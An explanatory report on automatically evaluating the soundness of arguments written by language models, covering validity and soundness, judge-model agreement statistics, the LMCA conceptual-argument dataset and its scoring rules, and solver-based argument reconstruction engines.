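# Automated evaluation of argument soundness in language model outputs

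## What does it mean for an argument to be sound, and why is it hard to check?

An argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, are offered in support of another, the conclusion. Since Aristotle, philosophers have studied what makes that support good or bad, and teachers, judges and journal referees routinely assess it. Large language models now write large numbers of arguments, on subjects from physics to moral philosophy, and their prose is fluent whether or not the reasoning holds. Automated evaluation of argument soundness tries to use software to distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that only sounds plausible.

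### Validity and soundness

Take a short example: "Ana is at work today, because it is Tuesday." The conclusion is that Ana is at work today, and the only premise on show is that today is Tuesday. That premise does not get anyone to the conclusion by itself. The speaker also relies on a claim that she leaves out, an implicit premise. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Ana is at work every Tuesday. (implicit)
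2. Today is Tuesday.
3. Therefore, Ana is at work today.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid even though its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so its conclusion is true.

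If Ana changed her contract last month and no longer works on Tuesdays, premise 1 is false and the argument is unsound, though still valid. Its conclusion may still be true, since Ana might have come in to cover for a colleague. Under her original contract, the lines can be rearranged into an invalid argument: Ana is at work every Tuesday; Ana is at work today; therefore today is Tuesday. On a Tuesday, all three statements are true, but the argument is still invalid because Ana also works on Thursdays, when the premises would be true and the conclusion false.

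A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. *A Framework for Evaluating*, a chapter of a reasoning textbook from the University of Minnesota Libraries, bases a marking procedure on this point. Students rate the truth of each premise, then the logic, and may rate the argument's soundness no higher than the lowest of those ratings. They do not rate the truth of the final conclusion. Doubt about the conclusion of an apparently sound argument is only a reason to go back and look for a flaw. For longer chains of reasoning, the chapter adds the verdict "sound but not shown". Its example starts from the false claim that lifeguards have to be extremely good-looking and infers the true claim that few people qualify as lifeguards. The next step, that most people should look for some other summer job, is a decent argument, but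 the false claim about looks does not establish its premise.

Implicit premises make soundness harder to check because the evaluator has to supply them. Ana's friend may have meant that Ana works every Tuesday, or that everyone in her office does, and one of these can be true while the other is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* discusses a real case in which a Humane Society co-ordinator supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that minor penalties would not deter enough. The argument depends on two unstated premises, that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better. A reader who thinks punishment is for restitution will reject the argument because of the first premise.

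### Arguments that offer no guarantee

Outside mathematics, few arguments are meant to be valid. People mostly argue about what will happen, what caused something or how to treat a new case, and they seldom have premises that guarantee a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes the main types. An inductive argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones: Ana was at work on each of the last ten Tuesdays, so she will be there next Tuesday. An analogical argument infers that what is true of one case is also true of a similar one: Ben has the same job as Ana and works on Tuesdays, so she probably does too. An explanatory, or abductive, argument infers the best explanation of the facts: Ana's coat is on her chair and her computer is running, so she is in the building.

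In all of these arguments, the premises could be true and the conclusion false. New information can also weaken them, whereas a valid deductive argument stays valid whatever premises are added. If we learn that Ana starts a holiday on Monday, for example, the ten Tuesdays give almost no support to the conclusion. Someone checking this sort of argument therefore has to look beyond the text, because the author may never mention the fact that undermines it.

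Philosophers disagree about how common deductive arguments are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing support for the view that deduction is the exception in human arguing, but it also cites philosophers who think that deductive reasoning is widespread, or that deductive validity should remain the main test. One can make any argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises hold, so does the conclusion", but any doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about the new premise, which somebody still has to assess.

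Most informal logicians replace validity with three criteria that go back to Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, whose 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense* helped found the field. The premises should be acceptable, meaning true or at least reasonable to grant. They should also be relevant, which requires only that they give the conclusion some support, and together sufficient, which requires enough support to warrant accepting it. In this report, a non-deductive argument is sound if its premises are acceptable and support its conclusion well enough.

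"Well enough" is a matter of degree, so no counterexample can settle it as the Thursday counterexample did for the invalid argument about Ana. Ten Tuesdays may be plenty for a friend deciding whether to drop by but far too few for a court weighing an alibi. Two competent graders can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an argument meets this standard.

### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

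Soundness is only one of the things people mean when they call an argument good. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) follows a standard division of argument quality into three kinds. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument can persuade an audience, through the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting tone and good arrangement. Dialectical quality is how far the argument helps resolve a disagreement, including by answering objections the other side would raise.

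An argument's persuasiveness, logical quality and dialectical quality can easily differ. A newspaper column for a four-day working week might tell the story of one exhausted nurse beautifully. It may persuade thousands of readers, but one nurse is very little evidence about a national policy. A memo on the same question might report output and sick leave at two hundred firms before and after the change. Its logic may be good, but almost nobody will finish it. If the memo also ignores the obvious objection that the firms volunteered for the trial, it does badly on dialectical quality too. Its logical score should also fall, because the objection bears on whether the evidence is sufficient.

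### Automated judges

An automated judge, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature, is a language model used to assess text, often the output of another model. Its verdict on an argument is a rating, a comparison, or a decision to accept or reject. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the first two as direct assessment, in which the judge gives one response an absolute score, and pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the third, common in mathematics and coding, in which the judge returns a yes or no on whether the work is correct.

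Comparing two arguments is easier than rating each one, and a statistical model can turn many comparisons into a ranking. Ocampo and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each argument a strength γ such that argument i beats argument j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. The ranking is only relative, so an argument can beat another unsound argument and still be unsound itself.

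The form of the question can also change the answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same material repeatedly, with 50 comparisons and 50 ratings for each of 29 tasks. The judges often named a winner even when their own average ratings showed almost no difference in quality. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Presentation order can also affect the verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) counted a comparison as resolved only if the judge preferred the same argument in both orders. A small judge model left the most pairs unresolved on logic and the fewest on rhetoric, while a much larger model did the opposite.

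### Why the final answer is not enough

Even when a question has a known answer, checking that answer doesn't show whether the argument is sound, because bad reasoning can reach true conclusions. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied real pupils' responses of this kind on the mathematics platform Eedi. A frontier language model reached 84% accuracy in detecting the misconception behind a correct answer, against 57% for an older, smaller model trained for the task.

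Language models make such mistakes too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models had written to hard physics questions. The final answer was right in 154 of them, but 24 of those contained a false step, which a check on the answer alone would miss. Most of the errors were harmless because the model corrected them later, made them in a side remark, or got a number wrong that did not affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the model had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. It argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", but the frequency actually goes down because of the added mass.

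Two in 237 is a small share, and it does not establish a general rate. Yeadon and colleagues calculate that a rule flagging every solution with a wrong final answer, and no others, would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888 without using any of the working. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed. The answer key itself was incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely.

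Pham, Le and Luu (2026) found a wider gap between answer and reasoning in *GRACE*. Human annotators checked each step of a model's reasoning against the documents it was supposed to rely on. Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose solutions on which automated judges had disagreed, so the figure may be quite different for ordinary output.

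Many questions have no answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no realistically accessible ground truth (an answer known to be right) and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is one such question. The paper proposes assessing the arguments and leaving the conclusion open. Even without knowing whether utilitarianism is correct, most people would grant that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare does not apply to a version of the theory that covers only finite cases. Scoring judgments of that kind takes a detailed rubric, and the scores can still be checked only against those of other careful readers.

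### Measuring agreement

Much of the evidence about judges, human or automated, therefore consists of comparisons between graders. Three statistics recur.

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators scored 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error.

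Pearson correlation, written r, suits numerical ratings. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, not whether the scores are the same. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats too high, yet has a correlation of 1 with an accurate monitor. Likewise, if one grader gives every essay ten points more than another does, their scores correlate perfectly.

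Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for luck. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement to expect if each grader tossed a coin weighted to their own pass rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 proofs and agree on 84:

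| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both graders passed nine proofs in ten at random, they would both pass a given proof with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. It is this low because, of the 18 proofs in the table that at least one grader failed, both graders failed only two. In Vanbelle and colleagues' worked example, two obstetricians agree on 85% of 20 fetal heart traces, a similar rate. But they call 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69.

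Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item falls into one category. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checking 100 edited texts agreed on 94 of them but got a kappa of −0.02, because one had passed 99% and the other 95%. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that chance agreement in such data comes so close to observed agreement that small fluctuations swing kappa widely, even below zero. A low kappa in such data is weak evidence that the raters are careless, because it mostly reflects how few bad items there were to disagree about.

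Kappa is easier to interpret when verdicts are evenly split. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs. If neither graduate tended to favour the first or the second argument, they would be expected to agree on 90 pairs by chance, and kappa would again be about 0.11.

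## How can an argument be scored when its conclusion is disputed?

Cooper and colleagues built the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset to assess arguments without settling whether their conclusions are true. Each entry pairs a position, which makes a claim or an argument, with a critique that tries to refute it. Human experts and a language model both rate the critique, and the model does well if its ratings are close to the experts' ratings.

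The underlying thesis is that people can agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion, especially when they know what the other side has already claimed, conceded or answered. In the paper's example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the best action produces the most welfare overall. Bob could reply that consequences are not all that matters, citing trolley problems, in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than the number of deaths. Or he could argue that the theory runs into trouble when amounts of welfare are infinite.

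Both replies are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The first is more central to utilitarianism but will always rest on appeals to intuition, whereas Bob can make the second very hard to dispute. Limiting the theory to finite cases almost completely answers the second reply, and a bare version of the first becomes weak if Alice has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive verdicts.

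Cooper and colleagues concede that the thesis is hard to justify theoretically, and appeal instead to the state of philosophy. Few of its big debates have ended, yet both sides usually recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, but philosophers can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on how strong it is, and some arguments are famous because philosophers cannot agree about them.

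*Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* discusses Peter van Inwagen's criterion that a philosophical argument succeeds only if it could convert any ideally rational agnostic to its conclusion. Van Inwagen holds that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis meets this criterion, and the paper disputes both the criterion and the result. Whoever is right, a pass-fail standard so strict that few or no arguments meet it cannot separate a good objection from a poor one. LMCA instead uses ratings from 0 to 1.

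### Where the conclusion affects the rating

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt the thesis. For *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, Tobia recruited 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology through a philosophy of religion blog. Each read two versions of the ontological argument, an attempt to settle God's existence by reason alone. Both versions define a being with "maximal greatness" as one that exists necessarily and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and both assume that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. One adds the premise that such a being is possible and concludes that it exists, while the other adds the premise that possibly no such being exists and concludes that none does.

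Both arguments are valid on the usual reading, but in Tobia's study 88% of theists called the first valid and only 65% called the second valid. An earlier survey by De Cruz also found that believers and atheists rate arguments about God differently, but her participants saw only the arguments' names and may have had different versions in mind, whereas Tobia's participants saw every line.

Validity ought to be the easiest thing to judge without regard to the conclusion, so the result is awkward for the thesis. But the evidence is limited, because the sample had only about ten atheists and ten agnostics, and the ten-point gap in each of those groups amounts to one person. The second argument is also harder to follow, since readers can see that it is valid only by supposing that the being is possible and deriving a contradiction. Some theists may have missed that step, and there were too few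 non-theists to show whether they would miss it as often. Participants also rated each argument's strength out of ten. On average, theists rated the first version 2.43 points higher than the second, and atheists rated the second 1.20 points higher than the first. This difference is less troubling, because someone who believes in God has a reason to accept one premise and reject the other.

LMCA raters cannot always leave the conclusion open. If a position rests entirely on a contested view, such as that God exists, and a critique simply denies that view, the critique's strength depends on who is right. The rubric limits this problem by giving low scores to bare disagreement. For example, if a position describes 10% of people as "not many" and the critique replies that 10% is a lot, the critique scores low unless it explains why. If it does give a reason, the rater has to weigh that reason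 and may have to judge the original dispute after all.

Intuition pumps, which are imagined cases meant to prompt a particular reaction, cause similar trouble. One position in the dataset is that lack of money does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, but someone whose government removed their legs just after birth unfree. Emery Cooper, the lead author, gave this critique an overall score of 0.35, while three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

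That was one of three large disagreements left after the raters spent seven to eight hours discussing a shared set of 52 critiques. Another concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live, and raters scored it from 0.13 to 0.70. They disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken it into account. The third disagreement was about what a text meant.

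Cooper and colleagues found that raters' views on the underlying questions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct still agreed closely on its strength. The thesis predicts this kind of agreement, but the evidence comes from a small group of raters, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

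Some of the remaining disputes come from missing context. One position is that selecting a deaf embryo during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find such views attractive at first, but they have well-known difficulties. The raters aimed for a score somewhere between the critique's initial appeal and its strength once those difficulties are taken into account, but they did not always agree where that was. A longer position that already discussed the difficulties would have resolved the disagreement.

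### Gathering the positions and critiques

The paper describes a version with 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The team adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from other datasets. Language models wrote most of the text of 68 positions, and people wrote 27 specifically for this dataset.

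Models wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. To find difficult ones, the team generated a large number, had its best automated judges rate them all, and added critiques on which those judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. Because this selection is not a fair sample of what models write, a judge's error rate on LMCA is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary model output.

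Except for some early ratings, raters weren't shown who or what had written a critique. Rating a short position and its critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. When two experts' ratings differed widely, they discussed the case, and an expert who had overlooked something could add a revised rating beside the original.

The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings in all, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have to request access.

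### The seven ratings

| Dimension | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the attacked claims are false | The attacked claims do not matter to the position |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks | It does nothing to weaken them |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true | Everything in it is false |
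| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what the critique argues | It is nearly impossible to tell |
| Dead weight | None of the text contributes to the critique | All of it contributes |
| Single issue | The critique makes one point | It makes several independent points |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense |

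One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". All three raters gave it 1 for centrality, because the position fails if a premise makes a moral claim. But they gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and one can accept it without accepting any moral claim. Another critique is that the second premise contains the "ought", because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Every rater gave this critique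 1 for both centrality and strength.

Centrality and strength are both proportions. Suppose that, on a given position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either is enough for Z. Z then has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refuted X would lower that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so attacking X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength is the proportion by which the critique should reduce confidence in the claims it attacks, for a reader who found them compelling beforehand. Only reasons about the subject itself count, so the remark that most philosophers reject dualism gets no credit as a critique of dualism.

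A critique can be entirely correct and still not weaken the position, if its points are true but irrelevant to it. Adding a false claim to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength. A dense but rigorous proof would normally get 1 for clarity, even if it is hard to read. Dead weight is text that conveys nothing, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any. A fallacy does not count as dead weight, because it is at least an attempt at an argument.

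Raters set the overall rating by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the prose around it is confused and mistaken. If a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

### Why only the product of centrality and strength counts

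Raters can agree about how much a critique damages a position and still disagree about which of the two scores should reflect it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a position in favour of approval voting, which lets voters vote for as many candidates as they like, and a critique arguing that the system is bad because it fails a certain criterion and that criterion is extremely important. Suppose that the system does fail the criterion but the criterion is not important.

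One rater may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion. That claim is central, but the critique barely weakens it, so she might give 1.0 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. A second rater may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the one criterion the critique discusses. The critique refutes that claim, but little depends on it, so he might give 0.1 for centrality and 1.0 for strength. Their scores differ by 0.9 on each dimension, but the product is 0.1 in both cases, which matches their shared judgment that the critique refutes about a tenth of the position.

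The same thing happens on a smaller scale with a real critique in the dataset, which argues that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically. A voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C might naturally approve both A and B, but if she is confident C will lose, she does better to approve only A. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore score models on the product alone. They keep the separate ratings because raters find them useful and because the division between centrality and strength is sometimes clear.

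### Turning ratings into a score

The paper's first measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, compares critiques of the same position. Let r be the expert's overall rating and m the model's. For each pair in which the expert prefers critique i to critique j, the loss is:

- 0 if mᵢ > mⱼ, so that the model agrees
- (rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2 if mᵢ = mⱼ
- rᵢ − rⱼ if mᵢ < mⱼ, so that the model reverses the order

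The loss for each position is the average over its pairs, and the overall loss is the average over positions. Suppose an expert rates critiques A, B and C at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's gap | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | same | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | same | 0 |

The error is 0.4 / 3, or 0.13. A model that gave all three critiques the same rating would get 0.27, and one that reversed every pair would get 0.53. On the paper's data, random ratings scored 0.173, which is low because many critiques of the same position have similar expert ratings. Weighting each pair by the gap between the expert's ratings keeps small differences from affecting the error much. If the expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them may not be a mistake, and the penalty is only 0.02.

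This measure takes no account of how high or low a model's ratings are, so a model that halved all its ratings would get the same score. Sometimes the level matters, for instance when someone wants to know whether a new critique is strong in absolute terms. The second measure compares the ratings directly. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the model's value and the expert's:

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

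If the expert rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss is instead 0.5 Δoverall + 0.5 Δclarity, because an expert who cannot tell what a critique means cannot reliably rate its other qualities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia 0.9 for strength, 0.9 overall and 1 for correctness, while Emery Cooper gave it 0 for all three. They agreed on everything else, so the loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

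Squared error, a more familiar choice, would reward hedged ratings. Suppose every expert rating were 0 or 1 and a judge made the right call four times in five. If it always answered 0 or 1, its mean squared error would be 0.20. If it made the same calls but answered 0.17 or 0.83, the error would fall to 0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83², or about 0.16, even though the judge would be no better at telling good critiques from bad. A judge that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, which is better than the 0.30 scored by a judge that answers only 0 or 1 and is right 70% of the time. On LMCA, Cooper and colleagues report that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than a constant guess of a little over 0.3, the dataset's average overall rating.

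The second measure uses absolute errors, so it would not reward the timid judge in this example, whose average error would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. But it still rewards a lucky starting guess, because a judge that can't tell which critiques are good will get a smaller error by rating everything 0.3 than by rating everything 0.6. The paper suggests that for some purposes researchers may need to adjust a model's ratings to match the spread of the human ratings before comparing models.

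According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the public leaderboard for the 2026 version uses a third measure, the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The model in the three-critique example would score 76. Because the human ratings are noisy, the highest achievable score is estimated at about 85. Unlike the ranking error, correlation uses positions with only one critique, but this means a judge can raise its score by recognising which kinds of text tend to be weak.

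### Weaknesses in the design

In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote itself, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique and ignoring its argument. Hiding the source from the human raters helped only partly, because they could often tell when a model had written a critique.

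*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether style was driving the scores of one open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the model gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written ones and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. So it was not marking critiques down for sounding like a model. Their fluent style may have raised its scores, but the dataset's selection method could also be responsible, since it favoured critiques that automated judges overrate. After training on expert ratings, the model gave none of these critiques such a high score. The improvement persisted on reworded critiques, so memorised wording cannot fully explain it, but the model may still have learned cues that survive a paraphrase, such as a preference for generic objections.

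The ratings also depend heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. The 2026 version has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 of its critiques, fewer than half, can have a second rater. The paper's ranking of models by pairwise error uses only her ratings as the reference. A model that gave the critique about freedom and missing legs an overall score of 0.70 would have matched two of the other three raters but differed from her by 0.35. She also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest automated judges, which may have moved her ratings closer to those of the models being tested. The team kept her original ratings, so anyone with access to the data can measure the effect.

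Finally, few positions have a good mix of strong and weak critiques. In the paper's version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, so they had no pairs to compare, and many others had only bad critiques. The ranking of models uses 856 pairs from 255 positions. Extra bad critiques can also lower the error for a serious mistake. If a position has one critique rated near 1 and ten rated near 0, it has 55 pairs, and a model that ranks the good critique last gets only ten of them badly wrong, for an error of about 0.18. With only one bad critique, the same mistake would give an error of nearly 1.

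## How does software rebuild an argument into premises and a conclusion?

LMCA raters score a critique as a whole, and they sometimes disagree about which claim it attacks. Reconstruction avoids some of this disagreement by rewriting the argument as a numbered list before anyone judges it. Each premise gets its own line, including any the author left unstated, so an evaluator can check whether each line is true. Philosophy students learn to do this by hand, and researchers have been building software to do it since about 2021.

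### Early systems

In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) trained a small language model to turn short texts into valid arguments. In one example, the text's conclusion is that destroying human embryos is unethical, and the stated reason is that intentionally killing innocent human beings is wrong. The reconstruction adds the missing premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being.

In their account, a reconstruction should be in good logical order (valid, not circular and free of unneeded premises) and should account for what the text says. These goals can conflict, so a text often has several legitimate reconstructions. The embryo text could equally rest on the conditional premise that if killing the innocent is wrong, so is killing an embryo. The choice matters to an evaluator because someone who doubts the embryo's moral status can reject the premise "a human embryo is an innocent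 human being", whereas the conditional gives no reason why embryos should count.

To make their training data, Betz and Richardson generated valid arguments from logical templates, then turned them into texts by dropping premises, adding irrelevant sentences and rewording the rest. They tested the trained model's reconstructions with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical inferences, and about 72% were valid. When they ran the model in 16 different ways on each text, virtually every text got at least one valid reconstruction. But the model had learned to produce a valid argument from any text, even a fallacious one, so a valid result was weak evidence that the original reasoning was good.

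*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) covers school science questions. Its annotators spent about 600 hours building 1,840 trees, in which facts combine into intermediate conclusions and finally into the answer. For example, one step combines the facts that reflective objects reflect light and that a mirror is a reflective object into the conclusion that a mirror reflects light. Each step had to be an inference a person would typically make, which is a looser standard than validity. Given exactly the facts it needed, a much larger model than Betz and Richardson's got 35% of the trees completely right.

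### Draft, test and redraft

Real prose is less tidy than templates and science facts. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, wanted to find criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers that rest on false premises, so they needed a way to list the premises of whatever reviewers had written. Their engine, known as AAR (automatic argument reconstruction), pairs a general-purpose language model with a logic program:

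1. The model copies out the criticism's conclusion and stated reasons word for word.
2. With the reviewed paper to hand, it drafts a list of premises and a conclusion, adding implicit premises where needed. It also translates every line into a logical formula and writes a key to the symbols.
3. It writes a short program that passes the formulas to a solver, which tests whether the conclusion follows. The model also checks whether the conclusion is already among the premises, which would make the argument circular. An invalid or circular draft goes back to step 2 with a note of the problem.
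4. The model uses the key to translate the formulas back into English.
5. Acting as a judge, the model compares this English version with the original criticism. If it finds the version unfaithful, its reasons go back to step 2.

The engine stops when a draft passes both tests. If no draft has passed after ten rounds, it returns the last one anyway.

Step 4 translates the formulas back into English because the solver tests the formulas, which may not match the sentences in the model's English draft. The translation shows the judge what the solver tested. It also tends to make the logical structure plainer, and argument theorists call this rewording "logical streamlining".

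A reconstruction can be valid and still misstate the original argument. One reviewer in the study remarked that it would be interesting to see how a cheaper version of a method performed. Without the feedback loop, the model produced a valid argument that the cheaper version should have been tried, which is a stronger claim than the reviewer made. With the loop, the model concluded only that the cheaper version would have been interesting to evaluate.

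Ryu and colleagues ran AAR on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and asked human annotators to rate faithfulness out of five. Single drafts were valid 89.5% of the time but averaged only 2.91 for faithfulness, so the model was evidently much better at producing a valid argument than at reproducing the reviewer's. With the loop, every reconstruction was valid and faithfulness rose to 4.47, after about three rounds on average.

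### How a solver tests whether the conclusion follows

The formulas are in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things, their properties and the relations between them. Take the earlier argument that Ana is at work today because it is Tuesday. Let d stand for today, T(x) for "x is a Tuesday" and W(x) for "Ana is at work on day x". The symbol ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The argument becomes:

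1. ∀x (T(x) → W(x))
2. T(d)
3. Therefore, W(d)

A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas all true together. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) states that premises entail a conclusion exactly when they are inconsistent with its negation, so this search can test validity. The solver receives the premises plus ¬W(d), the claim that Ana is not at work today. Line 1, applied to today, gives T(d) → W(d). Together with line 2, that makes W(d) true, which contradicts ¬W(d). The formulas cannot all be true together, so the argument is valid.

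In the rearranged version, Ana is at work and the conclusion is that today is Tuesday. The solver receives line 1, W(d) and ¬T(d). All three can be true at once, because Ana might be at work on a day other than Tuesday. This is in effect the Thursday counterexample, so the argument is invalid.

AAR's solver is Z3, which extends SAT solving to richer formulas, including those with "for every". No program can settle every question in first-order logic, so Z3 sometimes returns no answer. AAR's code then treats the draft as invalid, which may waste a round but does not let an invalid argument through.

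### The connecting premise

Most everyday arguments are not meant to be valid and would fail this test. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, found that AAR often distorted such arguments by forcing them into a deductive pattern. Their successor engine, GAAR (the G stands for "generalized"), gives the model instructions for handling deductive, inductive, analogical and abductive arguments. For the non-deductive types, the main device is a connecting premise: if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The inductive argument about Ana's attendance becomes:

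1. Ana was at work on each of the last ten Tuesdays.
2. If Ana was at work on each of the last ten Tuesdays, she will be at work next Tuesday. (connecting premise)
3. Therefore, Ana will be at work next Tuesday.

Without line 2, the solver would find a counterexample, such as a holiday. Line 2 gives the argument the form "A; if A then B; therefore B", which is valid whatever A and B are. An abductive argument needs two added premises. For example, an argument might conclude that Ana is in the building because her coat is on her chair and her computer is running. The first added premise is that her being in the building explains these observations. The second is that if the observations hold and her being in the building explains them, then she is in the building. A second version of GAAR replaces the four broad types with 60 narrower ones from a catalogue by Douglas Walton and colleagues,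 such as arguments from expert opinion and from precedent.

In the argument about next Tuesday, any doubt about the inference now falls on line 2. Reading that line as a formula in standard logic causes a further difficulty, because "if A then B" is then false only when A is true and B is false. Once line 1 is established, line 2 is true exactly when the conclusion is. If Ana catches flu and misses next Tuesday, line 2 was false and the argument was unsound, even though ten Tuesdays were good evidence. The formula doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the evidence was good has to read line 2 as an ordinary English claim about support.

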